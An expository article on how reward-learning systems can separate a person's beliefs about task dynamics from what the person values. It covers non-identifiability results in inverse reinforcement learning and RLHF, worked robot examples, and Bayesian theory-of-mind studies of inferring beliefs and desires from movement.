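# Inferring what a human partner believes about task dynamics and what they value

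## What is hidden and what the agent can observe

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what a person wants from evidence about that person, instead of receiving a finished objective from its designer. The evidence can be how someone steers a vehicle, the ratings they give a robot, or their choices between two pieces of text. This evidence depends on both what the person wants and what they think actions will lead to. Someone who misjudges what a machine can do will praise and choose things that do not serve their goals, and a system that assumes they have judged the machine correctly will learn the wrong goals.

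*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can handle every floor except hardwood, which is so slippery that the robot gets stuck. The robot therefore skips the living room, which has a hardwood floor, and cleans the rest of the house. The owner doesn't know about the hardwood problem, sees a skipped room, and gives this good behaviour a low rating. Another owner, who thinks the robot is meant to clean one room at a time, may give a high rating to a robot that is stuck in the living room and slowly cleaning it. Both owners want clean floors, but their mistaken beliefs lead them to give ratings that suggest otherwise.

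### Two models of one task

The usual formal framework is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, which rooms are dirty), a set of actions, and domain dynamics T(s'|s,a), which give the probability that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function scores states or actions, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

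The vacuum example needs two of these processes, and *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) describes both. The agent (the robot or AI system) acts under the true dynamics T and pursues a reward r_A that its designer engineered. The human believes the dynamics are T_H, which may differ from T, and has a reward model r_H, which may differ from r_A. Together, T_H and r_H produce the expected behaviour, which is what the human thinks the agent will or should do.

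Their example is a drone flying in a heavy wind that the person watching does not know about. The watcher expects a nearly straight flight to the goal, but the wind makes that impossible, and the drone's most efficient route is a wide curve. A zigzag takes more turns but stays closer to the straight line, so it is more explicable, meaning closer to what the human expects.

The agent cannot directly observe what the person values or what they believe about the task dynamics. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats the person's reward as a hidden state and their actions as observations of it. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability that someone with that reward would have acted as this person did, and rescales the results to add up to one. The agent can treat the person's beliefs about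 the dynamics as a hidden state in the same way, though most methods leave them out.

### From choices to values

An update of this kind needs a rule that links values to choices and leaves room for slips. The standard rule is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Simplified a little from the version in Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, it reads:

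P(c | C) = exp(β · v(c)) / Σ exp(β · v(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

Here C is the set of options open to the person, c is the one they pick, and v(c) is the value they attach to it. The coefficient β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If two options differ in value by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. At β = 0 they pick either option with equal probability, and as β grows the chance that they pick the better one approaches 100%.

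When the options are single actions, v is the long-run value of the action as the person sees it:

Q_H(s,a) = Σ T_H(s'|s,a) · [r_H(s') + γ · V_H(s')], summing over every next state s'

V_H(s') is the value the person expects from continuing from s'. It depends on both hidden quantities, belief and reward, but the agent can learn only about this combined value from the person's choice.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the rule, including that it is the least committal distribution consistent with certain facts about observed behaviour. The paper also argues that inferring values accurately will require richer models of human limitations. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the simple rule as the standard model of human decision-making for learning from preferences.

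Inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to observed behaviour. It swaps the input and output of ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes rewards and searches for good behaviour (*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and later methods replaced "optimal" with "noisily rational". A typical algorithm proposes a reward function, computes the value of every action under it, calculates how probable the person's actual actions would have been, and adjusts the reward to make them more probable. Many rewards usually fit equally well, a problem called non-identifiability, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists as a basic feature of the task. Computing the action values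 requires a transition function, and standard practice is to supply the true one. Herman and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, warned that a wrong transition model can make the reward estimate wrong, and listed the demonstrator's belief about the dynamics as an unknown separate from the real dynamics.

Learning from pairwise comparisons requires less from the person. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward function in which the probability of preferring a clip depended exponentially on its total reward. This is noisy rationality with two options, known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' scores to predict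 who wins. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods for aligning powerful AI systems, learns its reward this way.

Both families usually assume that the person knows the true dynamics. Gong and Zhang find this assumption, mostly unstated, throughout earlier work on demonstrations, ratings and comparisons. It is easy to miss in the comparison formula because the formula adds up the reward inside each clip and has no term for what the person believes will happen next.

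Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show why a person's beliefs matter with the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly, where each step has a reward of −1. Clip A is one step long and ends at the left edge. Clip B is two steps long. A has the higher summed reward, but a sensible person would choose the clip they believe brings the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around from the left edge to the right will choose A, while someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will choose B. A more refined formula, which scores each action against the best available one, can account for these beliefs but only works if they are correct. If the grid does not wrap and the person thinks it does, an agent using that formula infers a large reward at the left edge.

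Marklund and Van Roy propose adding a learned term for how promising the person finds the clip's final state. Under their axioms, the inferred reward function is then correct even when the person's beliefs are wrong. The added term accounts for the effect of the false belief but does not identify the belief itself.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose the vacuum's owner has five rooms, values each cleaned room at 1 and cares about nothing else, and β is 1. The agent shows the owner the start of two runs. In run A, the robot sets off for the four carpeted rooms. In run B, it heads for the living room, where it will get stuck on the hardwood and clean nothing. An owner who knows the robot gets stuck on hardwood compares 4 with 0 and picks A 98% of the time. An owner who thinks it can handle hardwood compares 4 with 5 and picks A 27% of the time.

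*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model of carelessness in which the person follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. This lowers the informed owner's 98% to 93%, which still makes the preference obvious. Because random slips favor each answer about equally, the agent can recover the underlying pattern from a long enough record.

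With more comparisons, the agent can estimate the misinformed owner's 27% more precisely, to within about four percentage points after a hundred and less than half a point after ten thousand, but the figure never moves towards 98%. If the agent assumes that this owner knows the true dynamics, it has to conclude that getting stuck in the living room is worth 5 to the owner, more than four clean rooms, and extra data makes it more confident in this conclusion. Gong's (2022) dissertation, *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between noise, which is the variation in errors, and bias, which is their average.

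If the agent infers the wrong reward, the error also carries over to new situations. Gong imagines a fully waterproof robot delivering parcels on a campus. A user who fears that rain will damage it prefers covered routes in wet weather. The agent learns that covered routes are valuable in themselves and keeps taking them in sunshine, even though they are longer.

Theory supports the contrast between bias and noise. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume that the agent knows the person's policy exactly, as if it had unlimited data. They measure the gap between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1. If the assumed transition function differs even slightly from the one behind the person's behaviour, the agent cannot guarantee a gap below 0.5, a level at which they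 describe the rewards as nearly orthogonal. With a wrong β, the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. The 0.5 figure is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling some out in advance might weaken this result.

The failure also occurs in simulations of ordinary small problems. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, generated demonstrations from a simulated user who acted almost optimally given mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm could not recover the reward when it assumed the true dynamics, but could when it used an estimate of the dynamics the user believed in. Gong and Zhang simulated a person who thought that a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct converged on the opposite of that person's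 preferences.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy-rational model with a fitted β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that overestimating β is especially harmful. This need not contradict Skalse and Abate, because with unlimited data a wrong β only rescales the reward, whereas with little data an overestimate leads the agent to read too much into each choice. However, lowering β can only weaken the evidence from a choice, not reverse what it indicates. In the vacuum example, an agent that already knew the owner's reward and fitted only β would settle on zero and treat the misinformed owner's choices as random. That is safer than concluding that the owner wants the robot to get stuck, but it discards everything the owner was trying to convey.

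### Wrong about where things are, wrong about what actions do

False beliefs about dynamics are easy to confuse with false beliefs about the current state. An owner who thinks the living-room door is open when it is shut is wrong about the state, and can correct the mistake by looking at the door. An owner who wrongly thinks the robot can drive on hardwood is wrong about the dynamics, and can correct the mistake only by watching the robot try or hearing about the problem from someone. The mistake about hardwood affects the owner's judgements wherever there is hardwood, not just for one afternoon like the mistake about the door.

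Whether a false belief is about the dynamics or the state depends on how the modeller describes the task. Gong and Zhang treat the unseen wind acting on the drone as a change in the dynamics. If wind speed were one of the state variables, ignorance of the wind would be a false belief about the state.

People also hold separate beliefs about how well the agent will act later on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. Two people can agree on what the steering wheel does and how bad a fall would be, yet choose different roads because only one of them trusts the car to drive well. In the paper's human study, priming people with different ideas of the agent's abilities significantly shifted their preferences.

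### Watching, asking for judgements, asking outright

An agent can observe what people do, including demonstrations, steering commands and physical corrections. It can also observe a person reaching for the off switch, which Jeon and colleagues interpret as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue. The person need not be trying to tell the agent anything.

An agent can also show a person examples of behaviour and ask them to rate one, compare several, or say which of two runs is more expected. Their answers are about the examples, so the agent still has to infer what they believe and what they value. The vacuum owner's low rating shows how that inference can go wrong.

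In direct querying, the agent asks about a belief ("Can this robot clean hardwood?") or a value ("How much do you mind a dirty living room?"). The answer to "Should it have gone into the living room?" is a judgement that mixes the two. Direct answers also need some interpretation. When a person writes down a reward function for a robot, Jeon and colleagues treat it as one more noisy choice, evidence of what the person intends rather than a definition of it. An owner who asks for "the living room first" may be stating a value that already reflects a mistaken belief about hardwood.

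According to the abstract of *Explicable Policy Search*, "directly querying" the human's believed dynamics and reward model "is impractical". The number of questions required gives this claim some support. In the seven-by-seven grid with four actions that Gong and Zhang simulated in 2020, T_H consists of 196 probability distributions, one for each pairing of state and action, which is too many to ask about in a questionnaire. But the user study in that 2020 paper, about a robot that fetches coffee in the rain, did question participants directly. Before showing them any behaviour, Gong and Zhang asked participants to rate, on five-point scales, how much more likely the robot was to spill the coffee while using an umbrella and how much they cared about the robot getting wet.

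## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

A user who keeps a parcel robot under cover when it rains may think that rain will probably damage the robot, but not mind the repair much. Another user may do the same because they would find damage disastrous, even though they think it is unlikely. For some combinations of how likely each user thinks damage is and how bad they consider it, the two choose covered routes equally often.

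### One record of choices, two users

Suppose the user loses 5 on the covered route because it takes longer. The open route causes no loss unless rain damages the robot, which happens with probability p and causes a loss of D, so the expected loss on the open route is p × D. Ana believes p is 0.5 and puts D at 12. Ben believes p is 0.05 and puts D at 120. Both expect a loss of 6 on the open route, so both see the covered route as better by 1. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, each of them takes the covered route 73% of the time.

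Suppose the true probability is 0.1 and the agent assumes that its user knows this. The agent infers an expected loss of 6 from the 73%, divides it by 0.1, and concludes that D is 60 for both Ana and Ben.

| | Believed p | D | Expected loss in the open, as believed | Takes the covered route | Expected loss in the open at the true p of 0.1 | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 73% | 1.2 | open |
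| Ben | 0.05 | 120 | 6 | 73% | 12 | covered |
| The user the agent infers | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 73% | 6 | covered |

The agent therefore keeps Ana's robot under cover, where she loses 5 a trip instead of the 1.2 she would lose on the open route. It also keeps Ben's robot under cover, which happens to be the right choice. But if the manufacturer improves the seals and the true probability falls to 0.05, the agent expects a loss of only 3 on the open route and sends Ben's robot out into the rain, although Ben's expected loss there is 6.

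Observing for longer only improves the agent's estimate of the product p × D, and every pair of values whose product is 6 predicts the same choices. Changing the detour's length doesn't help either. If the covered route's penalty were 8, for example, Ana and Ben would both take it 12% of the time. Belief and reward are therefore non-identifiable from these choices, so the agent can know exactly how often its user would take each route without knowing which route serves the user better.

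### When the way of choosing is unknown too

The agent in this example knows how Ana and Ben turn beliefs and costs into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an agent without this knowledge. The paper calls everything that leads from a person's wants to their behaviour a "planner", including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Formally, a planner is a function f that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if f(R) = π. The paper also assumes that the agent knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching the person.

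Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner f satisfies f(R) = π. To prove this, they take f to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. No matter what they wanted, a person with this planner would behave exactly as the observed person did, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever policy the agent then follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

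A planner that ignores its reward is an absurd model of a person, and the natural response is to make the agent prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper is about why this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and they describe three absurd explanations that are compatible with any policy. Applied to the parcel robot, they are:

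- The user would choose these routes whatever they wanted, and wants nothing.
- The user wants only to perform these very actions, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The user hates performing these very actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for the policy can be turned into a program for any of the three absurd explanations by adding a few lines. The simplest compatible explanation, whatever it is, is already nearly a program for the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. A few more lines turn it into a program for any of the three, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation.

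The explanation a sensible observer would give is probably longer, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, and which seems to affect prices for chocolate more than prices for wine. They argue for this part of the case without proving it, but they do prove that simplicity cannot settle even whether a person likes or dislikes something. A person with planner f and reward R behaves identically to a person with reward −R whose planner treats every reward as f would treat its negative. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so the explanation that Ana wants her robot intact and chooses sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that she wants it wrecked and chooses perversely.

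Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in this argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. The argument therefore depends on using a "reasonable" language, which has no settled definition. But a language designed to favour the right answer would already contain the knowledge that the agent lacks. They also consider penalising long running times, which does not solve the problem. They conclude that the agent needs what they call normative assumptions, about which desires are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot get these from observation alone.

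### Does a known decision process rescue the inference?

Gong and Zhang, whose 2020 method estimates beliefs and rewards together, write behaviour as C(R, M), where R is the reward, M is the person's model of the dynamics, and C is the computation that combines the two. They point out that this theorem depends on C being free to vary. An agent that knows only M can pick any R and then choose a C that turns the pair into the observed behaviour. Once C is fixed, each pair of R and M leads to definite behaviour, so the agent can no longer choose C to fit any R. They concede that "the non-identifiability issue is still there", and that having to learn the dynamics makes it worse.

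Gong and Zhang are right about the scope of the theorem, but the covered-route example shows that a problem outside that scope can still be impossible to solve. The agent knows C exactly, since it is noisy rationality with β = 1, and Ana and Ben still produce the same 73%.

An agent that knows C can conclude that p × D is 6 and, because p cannot exceed 1, that D is at least 6. It can therefore rule out a user who doesn't care about damage or who hopes for it, which an agent that doesn't know C cannot do. But it still can't tell which value of D from 6 upwards is correct, because each one fits if the user believes p is 6/D.

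In other tasks, we cannot tell whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it, even if we know their decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his manner that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and Alice acts rationally under both explanations. Her belief about Bob's hand determines whether she expects calling to win or lose money, so changing the belief we attribute to her reverses what we infer she wants. This reversal cannot happen with the parcel robot's agent, because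 no belief about rain can make the open route safer than the covered one.

### What stays open when the belief is known

Suppose the agent somehow learned exactly what its user believes. It would still not recover a unique reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 for economic models of choice: with the dynamics and the discount factor fixed, noisily rational behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The reward

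r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s'|s,a) · Φ(s') − Φ(s), summing over every next state s'

leads to the same behaviour as r, for any Φ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why. Choice probabilities depend only on differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so a change that raises all of them equally leaves no trace. If Ana also disliked sending the robot out in the rain at all, by any route, her choice of route would not reveal it. Researchers can add a normalising rule that selects one reward from the set, but the rule is a convention and carries no information about the person.

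This ambiguity is harmless while the agent stays in the environment where it learned, because all the rewards in the set lead to the same behaviour there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can cause errors once the agent moves to an environment with different dynamics. They note that combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. However, the agent would need to know what the person believed in each environment, and combining observations does not resolve the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where the planner is also unknown.

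The ambiguity grows if the reward can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose the agent knows that Ana believes p is 0.5. She might value damage at −12 and a safe arrival by the open route at 0. Or she might value damage at −2 and that safe arrival at −10, perhaps because the robot arrives muddy and someone has to clean it before use. Either way, her expected value for the open route is −6, so she makes the same choice. But at the true probability of 0.1, the open route is worth −1.2 to her in the first case and −9.2 in the second. Since the covered route is worth −5, the open route is better for her in the first case and the covered route is better in the second. The original example avoided this problem only by setting the value of a safe arrival to 0.

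### How much a wrong model of the person costs

Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, while keeping its expected value the same, is what Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. Their result that slightly wrong dynamics can lead to a badly wrong reward holds under these conditions:

- The reward may be any function of the state, the action and the next state.
- The agent's assumed rule for how rewards lead to behaviour gives the same policy before and after S′-redistribution. This is true of perfect optimality, of noisy rationality and of its close relative, maximum causal entropy.
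- The dynamics the agent assumes differ from the dynamics behind the person's behaviour for at least one pairing of state and action, by any amount.

The agent cannot rule out a gap of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, because two people can have opposite rewards (a gap of 1) and still behave identically where the dynamics differ. The agent gives the same answer for both, so that answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which two reward functions both favour moving right if the floor is slippery, but favour opposite directions if it is not.

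In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) had already proved that an agent with the wrong dynamics may infer a reward with the wrong best policies. They presumed that nearly correct dynamics would give nearly correct best policies, but the later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed. The 2022 paper also shows that if the person takes every action at least occasionally but always takes the best ones most often, an agent that assumes noisy rationality recovers the right best policies, even if it has the pattern of mistakes wrong.

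Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove a negative result. They measure the error in the agent's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the action probabilities the agent assumes and the real ones. For any task with continuous actions, any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, they construct a person who is arbitrarily close to the model by this measure and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. The squared error in the inferred reward still exceeds half of its largest possible value.

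The construction gives the person an extra liking for the recorded actions and changes almost nothing else. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, an action and the reward parameter θ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and a higher θ favours higher actions. The agent sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But this person overweights a tiny interval around the recorded action by a factor of a billion if their θ is below 0.001. Their true θ is close to 0, so the agent's estimate is off by almost the whole range. The interval can be so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, which seems right, because the quirk has to be exactly where the agent happened to collect its data.

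Their good news needs two conditions. The first is that a single reward fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity: as a function of the reward parameters, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some constant c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes someone less inclined towards an action, raising it further must not make them keen on it again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under these conditions,

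expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × the average KL divergence over the states the person visits

When the person's only peculiarity is a false belief about the dynamics, the divergence is in turn at most 2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. Δ is the gap between the believed and assumed probabilities, summed over the next states, for the state and action where that sum is largest. A smaller mistake about the person's beliefs therefore lowers the bound on the error in the reward.

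The upper bound can be very high, though. One of the paper's test tasks has five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the multiplier on Δ 75,000. With a belief gap of 0.01, the bound allows a divergence of 750, more than any two noisily rational policies in that task could have. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues give as an example, moving up is the best action for low and high values of the reward parameter but not for those in between.

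The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. On small grids where 30% of moves went astray, simulated people underestimated that figure, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the divergence. Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity. The agent had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy. In all of these experiments, however, the unknown reward was a single number, which leaves little room for the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe.

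Skalse and Abate object that a single best-fitting reward is rare in practice, that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined, and that two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. These objections are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible because they differ mainly in which rewards they allow. If the agent knows that damage carries a penalty D and that nothing else matters, it infers D by dividing 6 by the probability it assumes. Assuming 0.45 for Ana instead of 0.5 gives 13.3 instead of 12, a tolerable error. If the agent must also infer the value of a safe arrival, the error is no longer limited in this way.

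Even in the friendly case, the error in the inferred D depends on the relative error in the probability. Overstating Ana's 0.5 by 0.05 lowers the inferred D from 12 to 10.9, while overstating Ben's 0.05 by the same amount halves it, from 120 to 60. Guessing a person's beliefs is therefore riskiest when the disaster is rare. Hong and colleagues show that a better estimate of the belief leads to a better estimate of the reward, but Ana's and Ben's choices cannot provide a better estimate of the belief.

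### What breaks the tie

According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an analyst must restrict the discount factor, the reward or the beliefs before behaviour can identify the rest. For the parcel robot, this means the agent needs information from outside the record of routes.

One way to separate beliefs from values is to use a task in which the agent knows part of the reward. Suppose the delivery company promises to pay the user 4 if rain damages the robot. Ana's expected loss in the open falls from 6 to 4, and she now takes the covered route only 27% of the time. Ben's falls from 6 to 5.8, and he still takes it 69% of the time. The agent can divide each fall by the payment of 4 to get their beliefs, 0.5 for Ana and 0.05 for Ben, and then calculate D for each of them. In tennis, researchers know what a server is trying to achieve, so they can infer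 the server's beliefs from the serves. An agent can also learn someone's beliefs by watching them do several tasks whose goals it knows.

The agent can also fix what its users believe and then infer what they value from their choices. If it shows them test results that put the probability of damage at 0.1, and they accept the results, Ana takes the covered route 2% of the time and Ben 99.9%. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest the same for Alice, whose motives would become clear if she played a hand knowing Bob's cards. They warn that reading her motives this way already involves large normative assumptions. The method also fails if a user distrusts the test results, because the user keeps acting on the old belief and the agent misreads the choices as before.

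Prior assumptions, by contrast, add nothing to what the agent observes. Ana's and Ben's pairs of belief and value predict every choice of route equally well, so an agent that starts out thinking Ana's pair is four times as probable as Ben's will still think so after a million trips. Gong and Zhang knew of no remedy for non-identifiability except built-in assumptions of this sort, and their own method includes some. The usefulness of such a prior depends on its source. One based on surveys of what robot owners believe about rain could be very useful, but one that a programmer chose for mathematical convenience will settle the question arbitrarily.

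The agent can also ask its partner how likely damage is. The economist Charles Manski has argued for surveying people's expectations because choices alone leave this ambiguity. The answer need not be precise, since the choices have already fixed the product of this probability and D at 6. If Ana says the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, her D is between 10 and 15. If Ben says it is between 0.02 and 0.1, his D is between 60 and 300. These ranges are wide, but given the true probability of 0.1, they are narrow enough for Ana's robot to choose the open route and Ben's the covered one.

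## Food trucks and foraging: reading beliefs and desires from movement

Ana and Ben each made the same choice between two routes repeatedly. A person who moves around, looks at things and changes course gives an observer more evidence. Suppose a hungry student leaves his office, walks past a Korean food truck and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. An onlooker who knows that a Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus will probably guess that he wanted Mexican food and thought the truck was behind the building. The onlooker has inferred both a false belief and a desire for something that isn't there.

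Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model that makes guesses of this kind. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to explain what others do by what they think and want.

### Running a planner backwards

The model assumes that the student plans well, given what he believes and what he wants. It takes one combination of initial belief b and reward r, works out how a good planner with that belief and reward would move, and calculates how probable the observed path would have been. It does this for every combination on a grid and then applies Bayes' rule:

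P(b, r | path) = P(path | b, r) · P(b, r) / P(path)

P(b, r) is the observer's prior, and dividing by P(path) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The planner is noisily rational, and P(path | b, r) is the product of the probabilities of the path's steps.

The student's belief changes along the way, because he sees more as he walks. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write out the rule for a single look followed by a single action:

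P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the student starts with belief B₀ and desires D in situation S. His line of sight determines what he perceives (P). He updates his belief to B₁ and takes action A. The full model repeats this at every step of the path.

As with Ana and Ben, the walk round the building could mean that the student is confident of finding Mexican food and mildly prefers it, or that they doubt it is there but strongly prefer it. The observer has to use a prior to judge which is more likely, and even a prior that looks neutral favours one of them.

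Suppose that eating at a truck behind the building takes the student 6 more steps than eating at the Korean truck, that going to look and coming back takes 12 more, and that each step takes 1 off the value of his meal. The observer thinks Mexican food could be worth anything from 0 to 100 more to him than Korean food, with every value equally likely, and assumes that he always takes the better option. A student who is 80% sure that the Mexican truck is there should go and look if its food is worth more than 9 extra, because 0.8 × (9 − 6) = 0.2 × 12. This is true for 91% of the range. A student who is 20% sure should go only if it is worth more than 54 extra, which is true for 46%. Seeing the student walk there should therefore roughly double the observer's odds that he is confident rather than doubtful. If the range ran from 0 to 200, the odds would rise by a factor of about 1.3.

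Turning back is much more informative. The student can now see the Lebanese truck, so the observer knows what he believes about that parking spot and can infer what he wants from his choice. Returning to the Korean truck takes 6 more steps than eating where he is, so he must value Korean food over Lebanese by more than 6 steps' worth, whatever he believed when he set out.

Context can also help an observer infer which beliefs and desires led to an action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe Harold, who walks to the campus library and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try. The second explanation is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may be heading for the drop box.

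### What people thought the student was thinking

In the experiment, participants watched animations of a student crossing a small campus. Three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) served the campus, but it had only two parking spots, and one could be empty. The student could see the Korean truck from the start, while a building usually hid the other spot. Shading marked the parts of the campus he could not see.

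Participants rated how much the student liked each truck, from 1 to 7. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The results cover 16 members of a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the 2011 analysis, the correlation between the model's estimates and the average ratings was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs.

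The 2017 paper reports similar figures for 73 scenarios and compares the full model with three simpler ones. It describes the scenarios and participants so similarly to the 2011 paper that it seems to be a new analysis of the same data.

| Model in the 2017 analysis | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
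| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| No planner, only cues from the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that assumes the student has perfect knowledge cannot explain why he would walk round a building to reach a truck that isn't there. It fails completely at estimating beliefs, and its estimates of desires are also less accurate. In 2011, Baker and colleagues had also tried a model in which the student never updates his belief after looking, with correlations of 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

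The formula in the last row of the table has ten fitted weights and registers only which way the student walked, yet it predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that the formula's predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside each. Even so, the belief ratings from this experiment are weak evidence that people infer beliefs by inverting a mental model of planning.

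A second experiment, with 176 people recruited online, provides stronger evidence. Participants knew which of three food carts the figure preferred, but had to infer from his path where the carts were and whether the two he liked most were open. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement cues and 0.63 for the model in which the figure already knows everything. Knowing his desires in advance left participants with fewer unknowns.

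In both experiments, participants judged an animated figure that had no beliefs or desires of its own. The researchers generated its paths by combining starting points, buildings and routes. The studies therefore show how people attribute beliefs. They do not check a recovered belief against what a real person believed, so a correlation of 0.78 measures agreement with onlookers rather than accuracy.

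The onlookers could also be wrong, since Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are in situations where humans plan poorly. A model that assumes good planning would then match human judges because it makes the same error. That error matters a great deal for an agent that wants to know what its user believes, but hardly at all for one that wants to know what a watcher will infer from its movements.

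### Ignorance or temptation

People with accurate beliefs can also act against their own preferences, for example when they give in to temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, apply the inference to people who may be misinformed, inconsistent or both. Their model of a person includes initial beliefs, the value of each option, a level of noise and a discount rate k. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + k·d) of its full value. With k = 1 and steps of one day, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. "Naive" people do not foresee this change of mind, while "sophisticated" people do and plan around it.

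In one scenario, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café, passing a closed noodle shop, instead of the short route past a donut shop. She may have avoided the donut shop because she knew she would give in. Or she may have wanted noodles, thought the noodle shop was open and settled for the café when she found it closed. The model keeps both explanations, and in the second it links what she values to what she believed. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the path suggests that she likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the path is no evidence of how much she likes them.

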